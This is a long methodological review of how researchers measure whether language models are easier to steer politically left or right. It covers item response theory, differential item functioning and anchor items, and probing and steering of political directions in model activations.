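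Another method is to choose the scale on which the DIF effects are smallest in total. When all the items have the same discrimination, this means taking the median change. The log-odds changes in the example are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the median is 1, which is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that with equal discriminations the method always works if more than half of the items are sound. If the persona had altered three of the five items by the same amount, the changes would be 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, with a median of 2, and the method would treat the three faulty items as sound and flag the two sound ones.

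Researchers can keep faulty items in a test once they have identified them. Under partial invariance, they hold the sound items' parameters equal across conditions and let the faulty items' difficulty or discrimination vary. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* cites advice that two items with equal intercepts are enough to compare averages, and a simulation in which up to 80% of the items could vary without biasing the result. This is reassuring only if researchers know which items are sound. Chen and colleagues are wary of relying on as few as two, because losing either would leave the scale undefined.

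These corrections can change a study's conclusion. *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) compared depression in patients on dialysis with depression in a second group of patients. It at first found a difference between the groups, but this came mainly from one question about enjoyment. When the researchers allowed that question to work differently in the two groups, the difference was no longer significant.

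### A flagged item isn't always a bad one

Some interventions really do affect some parts of a trait more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analyses 24 trials of common antidepressants, in which 5,313 patients were rated on a 17-item depression scale. The drugs helped on average, but the spread of effects across items was almost as large as the average effect. The drugs worked best on six items that other researchers had already singled out as a purer measure of depression.

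An extra treatment effect on one item is statistically the same as uniform differential item functioning (DIF) caused by the treatment. Whether that effect is an error depends on what the scale is supposed to measure. For example, antidepressants improve mood more than sleep, but it would be odd to call a question about low mood faulty for that reason.

The same problem arises if a political questionnaire puts two traits on one scale. Suppose a persona moves a model 1.5 units right on economic questions and 0.5 on social ones. A test for faulty questions that assumes a single left-right scale may flag both kinds because neither matches the average movement of 1 unit, even if every question works well on its own axis. Wallin and Huang describe this as a general hazard of matching people on only part of what a test measures. Researchers studying steering therefore have reason to test economic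 and social questions separately before calling any of them defective.

Maeda and Lu found something similar in school exams. They trained language models to predict DIF from the text of about 42,000 questions and looked for the words that predicted it. Many of those words belonged to minor topics that the exams covered on purpose, so removing questions on those topics would have made the exams worse.

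Gilbert and colleagues also show the risk of ignoring such effects. In their simulations, standard errors were as much as 50% too small. When the treatment had larger effects on the items that people endorsed more readily, its effect also seemed to depend on how ill the patients were at the start, even though it didn't. The equivalent for political steering would be a false link between where a model starts and how far it moves.

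Small effects can also matter if they all go in the same direction. Suppose a persona makes ten items in a thirty-item questionnaire easier by 0.2 in log-odds. Each has a Δ of 0.47, which is negligible. But if the model is about equally likely to give either answer on those items, together they add about half a right-wing answer to its total. Researchers therefore need to add up DIF effects across the whole questionnaire as well as test each item.

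### What if every item shifts by the same amount?

All of these tests work by finding items that behave differently from the rest. They can't detect a fault that affects every item equally.

Suppose a rightward push raises the log-odds of the right-wing answer by 1.5 on all five items, and a leftward push lowers it by 1 on all five. There are at least two explanations:

| | Model's move to the right | Change in every item's difficulty under the rightward push | Model's move to the left |
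|---|---|---|---|
| Real asymmetry | 1.5 | None | 1 |
| Changed questionnaire | 1 | Down by 0.5 | 1 |

Both predict the same answers to every question. No item stands out, so a DIF test would flag nothing, however many runs were collected. A persona that made a model more likely to agree with statements in general would cause this problem on a questionnaire made up entirely of right-wing statements.

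This ambiguity also stops baseline answers from determining θ, because adding the same number, c, to θ and to every b doesn't change the answers. So any change in the trait would look identical to some matching change in the items. Psychometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that more than one set of values fits the data, however much data there is. When items differ in discrimination, a change in the items can look like a change in the trait only if it shifts every item's log-odds in proportion to that item's discrimination.

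The data do show how items change relative to one another. In the earlier example, item 3 rose by one unit more than each of the others, whichever anchor the researcher picks. But this comparison doesn't show which item is at fault. Even if every item changes equally, they may not all be sound, because faults could have shifted them all by the same amount.

Fixing one item's difficulty removes the ambiguity because it forces c to be zero. Every method has to make an assumption of this kind, either that one particular item is sound, that most items are, or that the faults average out to zero. Wallin and Huang stress that the answers alone can't justify any of these assumptions.

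The justification for treating some items as anchors has to come from outside the answers. People who haven't seen the results could read the persona and the questions, then choose as anchors the items whose subject and wording are unrelated to the persona. Separate experiments could check whether those items keep their difficulty when a prompt changes the model's tone or its readiness to agree but not its politics. Neither check is conclusive, because a persona might change how the model reads every question in unanticipated ways.

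Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis under different plausible assumptions and reporting how much the results change. If the rightward shift stays larger than the leftward one with every defensible set of anchors, the asymmetry is unlikely to come from a few faulty questions. If the asymmetry shrinks or reverses when the anchors change, we can't tell from the questionnaire which way the model is easier to push.

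## How can those tests be applied to a steered model?

A researcher could have many models answer the same questions at baseline, when pushed left and when pushed right, and then test whether the questions work the same way in all three conditions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for political pushes, but researchers have tried most of its parts on language models, and their results show what the full test would need.

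### Who counts as a respondent?

Psychometric methods need respondents who differ from one another. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on whether a language model is one respondent or a population. Some studies treat repeated runs of one model as if they were different people.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for people because they all come from the same latent position. Factor analysis estimates an item's loading from how strongly its answers correlate with the answers to other items. If runs differ only by chance, these correlations are weak, and the loadings will be near zero however good the questionnaire is.

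This may explain part of an example from Sühr and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 a personality test 100 times and found that an item about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample. The trait therefore explained about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to that item and 36% of the variation in people's. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. The low loading could mean that the item doesn't measure open-mindedness in GPT-4, or just that GPT-4 was equally open-minded in every run. Their tests with personas are better evidence because personas create real variation, and they didn't find invariance between people and models in those tests either.

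One alternative is to use many models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. Models from one developer are less independent of each other than strangers are, but they can still differ widely. On the main dimension that separated the models, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of the 50.

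A researcher studying a single model can give it many personas instead. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had GPT-OSS-120B answer questions about digital skills as 1,300 Korean adults. The answers looked reliable by the usual measure of internal consistency (about 0.94). But the model gave the lowest answer at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 14% to 22% for real adults, and the personas' scores were only about two thirds as spread out as real adults' scores. Personas can also interfere with steering. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a steering vector had no visible effect once the prompt described a character.

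The claim being tested should determine what researchers sample. To test whether language models in general are easier to push to the right, they need a sample of models, but to test whether one particular model is, they need to run that model in many neutral contexts, with different backgrounds and prompt wordings. In both cases, repeated runs only reduce the noise in each answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating variation between runs as variation in a population.

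Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, works out what each kind of repetition buys. In simplified form, for N items, W wordings and R runs:

variance of the average = V(item)/N + V(wording)/W + V(item × wording)/(N × W) + V(run)/(N × W × R)

Extra runs shrink only the last term, which is usually small already. On a safety benchmark, moving from one prompt and one AI grader to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight runs cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In Messing's examples on safety and ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources of variation were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. An asymmetry that looks certain after a thousand runs of one prompt may therefore disappear with another prompt.

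### Separating refusals from ideology

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, fitted item response models to language models' political answers. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues in the United States. They fine-tuned (further trained) ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B to produce a left-wing and a right-wing version of each. These four versions and the two originals responded to every statement 105 times in their own words. Another model, Mistral Small, classified each response as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal.

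The analysis has two stages. The first predicts whether a model refuses, using the two-parameter formula with refusal in place of the right-wing answer. The second takes the remaining answers and estimates how far left or right they are, using a version of the formula for ordered categories. Both formulas contain the same error in print. With x = a(θ − b), they read

e^x / (1 − e^x)

when they should read

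e^x / (1 + e^x)

With the minus sign, the formula gives a negative probability whenever x is above zero. The sign is probably only a misprint, because Wachter and colleagues fitted the models with standard software.

The refusal rates varied enormously:

| Model | Original | Left-wing version | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

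Wachter and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is far less biased than earlier studies claimed, because it mostly avoids taking a side. They are right to separate refusals from opinions, since a forced choice would have turned many refusals into apparent views. But frequent refusals don't show that a model is balanced. ChatGPT answered about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, so its ideology score rests on a small and probably unusual selection. They also call the original Llama balanced because it scored between its two partisan versions. This shows only that the extra training moved the model in both directions from its starting point, which could still have been well to the left.

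The sample is also smaller than it looks. Wachter and colleagues wanted at least five respondents per item and collected 630 responses to each statement, but these came from only six models. The estimated difficulties therefore describe differences between those models, four of which the researchers had made partisan.

The partisan versions are still a good idea because they provide answers from both ends of the scale, but the fine-tuning data then partly define what counts as left and right.

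### Do the questions work the same way in people and models?

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave four models information about real people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people. None of the comparisons between people and their imitations reached metric invariance, which requires equal loadings. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger for the imitations.

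Zhang and Ma also compared each model with itself under prompts that gave more or less information about the person. This comes closest to the missing steering test, because only the prompt changes while the model and the items stay the same. For every model except GPT-OSS-120B, the items generally grouped into the same five traits under each prompt. This shows only the weakest level of invariance, and none of the prompts steered the model toward a particular side.

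Other evidence suggests that problems would start at the stronger levels of invariance. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between simulated men and women. Requiring equal loadings barely changed the fit, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index from 0.953 to 0.932, about twice the 0.01 drop that Wu and colleagues accept. A description of the respondent can evidently change how easily a model endorses an item without changing what the item measures, and this distorts comparisons of average shifts.

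Questionnaires can fail these tests in the same way when people answer them. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found equal loadings across racial groups in all four of its datasets, but unequal thresholds in three of them.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls invariance "both trivial and irrelevant" as an indicator of how well a model simulates people. It argues that models' answers are still so far from human ones that failing a strict test tells us little. That is a fair complaint about grading simulations, but it doesn't apply to steering, where researchers compare a model with itself. They need invariance between models and people only to express a shift in human terms, such as the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican.

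### Faulty items in translated tests

DIF tests can be run on data from language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages. Every model answered every version, just as every model would answer under every push in a steering experiment. The researchers estimated each problem's difficulty in each language, used anchor items to put the languages on the English scale, and tested whether the remaining problems were harder or easier than in English.

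Between 34% and 63% of the tested problems showed significant DIF, depending on the language, with an average of 48%. The average change in difficulty was 1.14 in log-odds, enough to move a model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to either 76% or 24%. On a broader multiple-choice exam, the share of items with DIF ranged from 21% to 69%. These questions have right answers, and translators were trying to keep the questions the same. Political statements might well be less stable when a prompt is meant to change the answer.

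The anchors are the weak point. Dhar and colleagues chose the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, using the same data they later tested, so a problem that looked stable by chance could become an anchor. The percentages also exclude the anchors. If all the anchors were sound, including them would lower the average rate among the maths problems from 48% to about 36%.

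Two studies of AI graders come closer to a test across prompts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reversed the order of the questions in a prompt about hate speech and tested whether the graders became stricter. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) let each wording of a grading prompt have its own discrimination and thresholds, while holding the quality of the graded text constant. It could hold quality constant because rewording the prompt doesn't change the text. A political push is meant to change the latent position, so a steering study can't hold that position constant and has to rely on anchors.

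Political studies haven't taken this step. Törnberg and Schimmel's statistical model gives each question and each language model its own starting level, but it gives each identity cue the same effect on every question, so it can't show whether a few questions produced most of the rightward shift. This can easily happen. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared English and Spanish answers to the Political Compass, five statements accounted for 57% of the movement on the economic axis and 38% on the social axis. If all the statements had moved equally, five would have accounted for 28% and 12%.

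### A test for opposed pushes

A good study would use a few dozen models from many developers and give each model every question in every condition. Models differ in which questions suit them. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for this to the usual formula. Comparing each model with itself across conditions also removes these differences, as long as steering doesn't change them.

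The pushes should include personas and identity cues, each at several strengths. Matching left-wing and right-wing pushes in strength is the hardest part. The researcher can't adjust the prompts until they move the models equally, because that would erase the asymmetry under study. Instead, people from both parties could rate how far each persona or asker is from the centre, without seeing any model's answers. The researcher would then pair each left-wing prompt with a right-wing prompt rated equally far from the centre. Testing several strengths matters even more for steering vectors, because equal steps in strength may not have equal effects. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, the model's choices switched at unevenly spaced points as the strength rose.

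The statements should vary in difficulty on both sides of the models' baseline position. Each needs several wordings, including a reversed one. Wachter and colleagues' list already contains some reversed pairs, such as one statement that puts public services ahead of low taxes and another that puts low taxes first.

The researcher should choose the anchors before collecting any answers, with help from readers who have seen the prompts and the statements. But this isn't enough by itself. Levy Yeyati and colleagues checked all 62 Compass statements for changes of meaning in translation before looking at the answers, and flagged ten. Those ten made up about 16% of the questionnaire and accounted for 17% of the movement between English and Spanish on one axis and 22% on the other, so they moved little more than the rest. The researcher should therefore also test the proposed anchors in a pilot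 study on one set of models, then use those that pass in the main study on a different set.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* cites work suggesting that anchor items need equal loadings across groups but not equal thresholds. That is too lenient for a steering test, because a change in the anchors' thresholds would look like a shift in the model's political preferences.

The researcher should analyse refusals separately, estimating an effect for each push and each statement. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does something similar for Chinese and English, with one test of whether a model answers an item and another of which answer it gives. The analysis of political positions can then use only the statements that a model answered in all three conditions. If a model mostly refuses the most extreme statements,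 the remaining ones will be unrepresentative, so the researcher should also check how much the result changes when refusals are counted as left-wing or right-wing answers.

For the answers that remain, the model could be

log-odds of the right-wing answer = θ + s(push) − b(item) + c(wording) + k × h(push) + d(item, push)

The first four terms are the model's position, the shift the push produces, the item's difficulty and the effect of the wording. The new term h is the change in the model's readiness to agree with statements. It is added when agreeing is the right-wing answer (k = 1) and subtracted when agreeing is the left-wing answer (k = −1). The last term, d, is the extra shift a push produces on a particular item. The researcher sets d to zero for the anchors, which fixes the scale, and sets s, h and d to zero at baseline.

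The shifts s should also be free to vary between models, since some models are more steerable than others. If items differ in discrimination, θ + s − b has to be multiplied by each item's discrimination.

Suppose the experiment produces these changes in the log-odds of the right-wing answer:

| Statements | Push to the right | Push to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors where agreeing is right-wing | +1.3 | −0.7 |
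| Anchors where agreeing is left-wing | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| A right-wing statement on immigration (not an anchor) | +2.5 | −0.6 |

Using only right-worded anchors would make the model appear almost twice as easy to push right as left. Averaging over both kinds of anchor gives equal and opposite shifts of +1.0 and −1.0. The remaining 0.3 comes from the model agreeing more readily under either push. The immigration statement moves 1.2 further right than the right-worded anchors do, so its d for the rightward push is 1.2.

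The hypothesis of equal and opposite latent shifts is

s(right) + s(left) = 0

A positive sum means the models are easier to push right, and a negative sum means they are easier to push left. The researcher should decide in advance how small a sum counts as zero, because failing to find a difference isn't evidence that the models are equally easy to push both ways. A limit of 0.2 in log-odds would be reasonable, since that is about 5 percentage points for a question that starts at 50%.

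The number of models tested largely determines whether the study can settle the question. If the sum varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 0.52 with six models and 0.16 with 40. With six models, a true difference of 0.2 would be too small to detect reliably, however many times each model answered.

Researchers could try these tests on the answers Bućan and colleagues published. The data don't include multiple wordings of each persona or anchors chosen in advance, and seven models are too few to establish equality. But the answers could still show whether the asymmetry between authority and liberty comes from a few items.

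### What would each result mean?

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scores move further right, but the latent shifts are equal and opposite | The starting point, the wording or a few items produced the asymmetry |
| The latent shifts are equal, but readiness to agree changes | A response habit distorts any questionnaire with more statements from one side |
| The latent shifts are equal, but one push causes more refusals | A rule about which questions to answer, not a difference in position |
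| The latent shifts are unequal under personas but equal under identity cues, or the reverse | The asymmetry belongs to one kind of prompt, perhaps because the two versions weren't equally strong |
| The latent shifts are unequal in the same direction under every kind of push | The models really are easier to push one way, and a latent preference is one possible cause |
| The result reverses when the anchors change | The questionnaire can't answer the question |

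Even a consistent asymmetry wouldn't show which side the models prefer. Researchers would need to check how the latent shifts vary with the models' baseline positions, using one set of baseline runs to measure the positions and another to calculate the shifts, so that random error doesn't create a false correlation. A smaller rightward shift in the more left-leaning models would suggest resistance, while a larger one would fit accommodation or a weakly held position better. If every model shifted further to the right than to the left, wherever it started, a hidden right-wing preference would become more plausible, but so would the possibility that the right-wing prompt was stronger than its raters thought.

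### Does politics fit on one scale?

The design so far puts every statement on a single left-right scale, which can hide a difference between economic and social shifts. Wachter and colleagues accept that American ideology has separate economic and social dimensions, but they used one scale because theirs was a pilot study.

Researchers can assign each statement to either the economic or the social dimension in advance, then estimate a shift on each dimension for every push. For example, a rightward push might move a model 1.2 to the right on economics and 0.8 on social questions, while a leftward push moves it 1.2 and 0.2 to the left. With equal numbers of statements, a single scale would show shifts of 1.0 and 0.7 and suggest a general asymmetry. Separate scales would show that the asymmetry is entirely social. The hypothesis of equal and opposite shifts then has to hold on each dimension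 separately.

A purely economic push may also change a model's social answers, since models tend to move economic and social views together, as Bućan and colleagues found. Researchers can check for this by recording what each push does to every scale. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) did this outside party politics, deriving a steering vector for each of 16 questionnaire subscales and measuring how all 16 responded to each vector. In Llama 8B Instruct, the side effects modestly resembled the correlations between the same traits in people, with a correlation of 0.28. When vectors for nine of the subscales were built in a different way, the correlation was 0.14 and could have been chance. The side effects may therefore depend as much on how the researcher built the push as on how the model organises its views.

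The dimensions that separate people may not be the main ones that separate models. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, one dimension explained 47% of the variation in scores across all 45 questionnaires. It reflected both how readily a model claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations and how socially desirable the statements were. The questionnaires covered subjects such as personality, values and well-being, so this dimension may matter less for political opinions. But a model's response to "I am proud of my country" could depend on whether it will claim to feel pride. "People should be proud of their country's achievements", from Wachter and colleagues' list, largely avoids that problem.

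### Is an altered item a fault or a finding?

A stronger objection is that DIF analysis could lead researchers to discard the bias it should detect. If a conservative persona makes a model far harsher on immigration but shifts its other views only moderately, the immigration items will show DIF. A researcher who dropped those items as faulty would report equal shifts and miss the most important result.

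This is a good reason never to drop an item just because a test flags it. The model above keeps every item and estimates its extra shift, d, alongside the general shift, s. Interpreting d requires several statements on each topic. In the example, the immigration statement moved an extra 1.2 to the right. If other immigration statements show the same extra shift in every wording, including the reversed ones, then steering has changed the language model's expressed view of immigration more than its other views. If only the version that says "illegal immigrants" shows it, the phrase caused the extra shift.

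Sometimes the scoring is at fault. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, an authoritarian-left persona rejected racial superiority, and this counted as a libertarian answer. A DIF test comparing this persona with an authoritarian-right one would probably flag the statement, even though the answer suited the persona.

Whether a topic's extra shift counts as the bias depends on the claim being tested. A general preference for one side should appear on the anchors and across unrelated topics, so an extra shift on immigration alone is poor evidence for it. But if the claim is that a chatbot treats immigration unfairly, d is the result and s is the background.

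## Is a political direction inside the network a preference?

Researchers have found directions in language models' activations that track the left-right political divide, and steering along them can change what a model writes about politics. So far, these directions show that models represent how each side talks and can reproduce it, but not that a model prefers either side. Looking inside a model is still worthwhile because questionnaire answers alone can't settle whether steering changed the model's position or changed what the questions measure.

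### How to read activations

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a separate list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

The x's are the activations and the w's are the weights. To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts, such as tweets by Republicans and Democrats, through the model and chooses the weights that best predict the labels. The weights also define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of them to the activations raises the score. A probe will pick up anything that predicts the label, whether or not the model uses it.

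A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Features come without labels, so researchers read the texts that activate each one most strongly and judge what it stands for.

### Politicians, news outlets and votes

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B to write a statement as each of 552 members of the 2019–2021 US Congress. The prompt gave little more than the politician's name. They trained a probe on each attention head (a component that combines information from different words) to predict the politician's score on a standard left-right scale based on votes.

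For politicians left out of the training, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores in all three models. With randomly shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones, which suggests that the information lies along a roughly straight line.

Party membership could account for most of the 0.85 correlation. If two parties are equally large and their members' scores don't overlap, a probe that ranked politicians by party alone, with random order within each party, would reach about 0.75. But the same probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had captured more than a list of politicians' scores.

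The probe readings also changed within a single essay. When Mistral 7B presented both sides of the immigration debate, the probe registered a liberal perspective during the supporters' arguments and a conservative one during the opponents'. The reading followed the view being described, which the model didn't have to hold.

Adding the probe's weights to the activations shifted the slant of the models' essays in the intended direction. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tested whether directions built this way also affect other tasks. Steering Llama-2 7B to the left made it label more political statements as conservative, as a more left-wing rater might. Qwen-2.5 7B mostly did the same, but Llama-3.1 8B mostly did the opposite.

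The directions had less effect on simulated votes. When asked whether a liberal would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, all three models nearly always chose Biden, however strongly Zhang steered them. When the voter was conservative, steering Llama-2 to the right made it choose Biden *more* often. Zhang suggests that voting may depend on a different internal dimension. A liberal voter's choice is also fairly obvious, so a model could keep choosing Biden despite the steering just by predicting correctly.

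A single left-right direction may also combine several political concepts. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for different political concepts in eight open models and found that these could distinguish concepts that a single axis mixes together.

### A party direction learned from tweets

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a party direction in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Probes trained on the activations did much better from about the middle of the network onward. At layer 18, the probe had a 93.5% chance of scoring a Republican tweet from outside the training data above a Democratic one.

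Tam takes this gap to mean that the model holds more partisan information than its answers show. That is plausible, but the two figures measure different things. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled tweets, while the model answered without being given any.

Some of the information was recognisably political. Of the ten autoencoder features most useful for telling the parties apart, five each responded almost entirely to tweets from a single party. One responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights.

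Tam then changed the activations at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. The change also affected its answers to some prompts that weren't about politics. Asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

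The results were less orderly when Tam removed the party component. The model described Bernie Sanders neutrally and gave both sides on the minimum wage. But it took a conservative view of Medicare for All, saying it would be a step back for patients, and a liberal view of repealing Obamacare, saying it would cause a public health crisis.

Tam offers three explanations for the remaining lean:

- The model may lean left because of its training, with the lean spread throughout the network.
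- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, so removing one leaves the others.
- Later layers may rebuild the signal after its removal at layer 18.

The first explanation fits the examples poorly because they don't all lean left. Tam counts the completion about enlarging the Supreme Court as left-leaning, but it described the idea as "a disaster for American democracy". In 2020, the year in the completion's invented newspaper byline, support for enlarging the Court came mainly from Democrats.

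### Why do balanced answers score as Republican?

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 prompts to see what the tuning had changed. Some prompts were political, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and others were about science or cooking. Tam scored the layer 18 activations with the probe from the tweet study, where a positive score means Republican.

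| | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic tweets | −0.086 | Not given |
| Republican tweets | 0.080 | Not given |
| Base model, 84 prompts | 0.101 | −0.500 to 1.253 |
| Tuned model, 84 prompts | 0.169 | −0.011 to 0.388 |

The base model often took a side. It completed a prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's voice, and one about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, in the ACLU's. The tuned model described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments on each side of the abortion debate. Tam judged all of its answers balanced, though the study includes no ratings by independent judges.

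Yet the tuned model's average score, 0.169, was twice that of the average Republican tweet. Tam used an autoencoder to split this score into three parts. A constant that the autoencoder adds to every text contributed 0.114, the features contributed 0.041, and reconstruction error contributed 0.013. Most of the features' contribution came from a single feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points and cited sources. Of the tweets that activated it most, 18 were by Republicans and 2 by Democrats. The tuned model writes in that style, so its formatting makes its score slightly more Republican.

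Tam's explanation of the constant is less convincing. Tam says it reflects where the average congressional tweet falls on the scale, but that average must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't be 0.114. The constant is also part of every tweet's score, so it can't explain why the prompts score higher than the tweets.

Zero on this probe is near the midpoint between two groups of tweets, not a political centre. Other kinds of text can score above or below zero for reasons unrelated to politics. To find the centre for chatbot answers, a researcher would need left-wing and right-wing answers in the same format. If the left-wing answers averaged 0.10 and the right-wing answers averaged 0.26, the midpoint would be 0.18, and a model at 0.169 would be very slightly left of centre.

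The removal experiment sets the party component to zero, which doesn't make a model neutral. On prompts like these 84, this change would move the average score 0.169 toward the Democratic side, about the distance between the two parties' average tweets.

The narrower range of scores is also hard to interpret. Tam warns that the base model's scores have no reliable partisan meaning, because the probe was trained on the tuned model. If the tuned model received the prompts in chat format, every prompt ended with the same formatting symbols, which could make the activations more alike whatever the topic.

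### Did tuning disconnect the party direction?

Tam argues that tuning leaves partisan knowledge in place but cuts its connection to the text the model writes. Across 84 prompts, five features with clear political content were sometimes active in the base model but never in the tuned one. Tam then added two of these features to both models' activations while they completed 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke". The tuned model still described them neutrally, even though adding the feature changed its party score by 1.46, almost nine times the distance between the parties' average tweets.

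Tam calls this "severing", which is too strong. In the tweet study, pushing the same tuned model along the whole party direction did reverse its positions, so the connection evidently still works under some conditions. Tam accepts this by calling the neutrality fragile.

The prompt format may also have mattered. The completions in the tweet study read like newspaper articles, while the tuned model in the before-and-after comparison answered like a chatbot. If the researcher used the chat format only in the comparison, the model may have written partisan text in the tweet study because it wasn't acting as an assistant.

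### Do forced choices create the left lean?

Tam suggests that the left lean reported in other studies may come from their format. A model that must agree or disagree can't answer that there are arguments on both sides, and its forced answers may happen to match what the questionnaire counts as progressive.

Tam didn't give the model a forced-choice test, so the study can't compare the two formats. Other evidence suggests that format isn't the only cause of the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same survey, and the base models didn't lean clearly left, so tuning must have contributed. The lean also appears in free text. Kim and colleagues had their models write about nine issues, starting from "I believe that", and even without steering, each model's average essay leaned liberal. Whether a prompt asks for an opinion may matter more than whether it offers fixed answers.

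A lean that appears only under pressure can still be a real disposition. Some people would rather not discuss politics but always vote for the same party. Tam's evidence does support the narrower claim that a model that leans left on questionnaires may write balanced text when the prompt allows it.

Both of Tam's studies cover a single small model, last updated in 2024, and larger models may store partisan information differently. Most companies that make leading chatbots don't release their models' weights, so outside researchers can't repeat this work on those models.

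### Knowing, using and preferring

A political journalist can usually guess a politician's party from a speech, and a good satirist can write a speech for either party. Neither skill reveals how they vote. The same distinctions apply to a direction in a model's activations:

- The model **knows** what partisans say if a probe can tell left-wing text from right-wing text.
- It **uses** that knowledge if changing the activations along the direction changes what it writes.
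- It **prefers** a side if something in the activations leads it to favour that side when the prompt doesn't ask it to.

The studies by Tam and by Kim and colleagues provide good evidence of knowledge and some evidence of use. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) comes closer to addressing preference. It defines a model's "ideological depth" as how robust and complex its internal political representations are, and measures it partly by steerability. But a model could represent politics in detail without favouring any political position.

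Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, found a clear example of a model that can tell liberal words from conservative ones without favouring either. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts about 9,493 common words and measured where each word fell between liberal and conservative and between good and bad. With no system prompt, the two positions were unrelated (correlation 0.02), and telling the model to be a helpful assistant produced only a weak link (0.21). When told to respond as a liberal Democrat, the model placed liberal words much closer to "good" (0.75), and it did the same for conservative words when told to respond as a conservative Republican (0.79).

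This model can distinguish liberal words from conservative ones without treating either as better, until a prompt assigns it a political side. This evidence covers only associations between words, so the model might still favor left-wing policies when it has to choose between policies.

The same study found that probes for truth and morality, trained with no persona, gave politically slanted ratings when the model took on a partisan persona. A steering study therefore can't assume that a probe measures the same thing under every persona, so the problem of measurement invariance also arises inside the network.

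### A direction fitted to choices

What a direction means depends on what the researchers trained the probe to predict.

| Study | What the probe learned to predict | What a good prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A politician's voting record | The model knows where politicians stand |
| Tam | The party of a tweet's author | The model can tell the parties' tweets apart |
| Gilg and colleagues | The model's own choices between tasks | The activations reflect what the model tends to choose |

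Only Gilg and colleagues' probe was about the model's own preferences. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose, and used the choices to give every task a value. They then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict these values from the model's activations. On tasks not used in training, the predictions correlated with the values at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

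A probe like this might just recognise types of task. To check, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate model that only encodes the text of each task, and this second probe predicted the choices less well. They also changed the models' preferences while keeping the tasks the same, by adding a line such as "You adore cheese". This shifted both the choices and the first probe's scores, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

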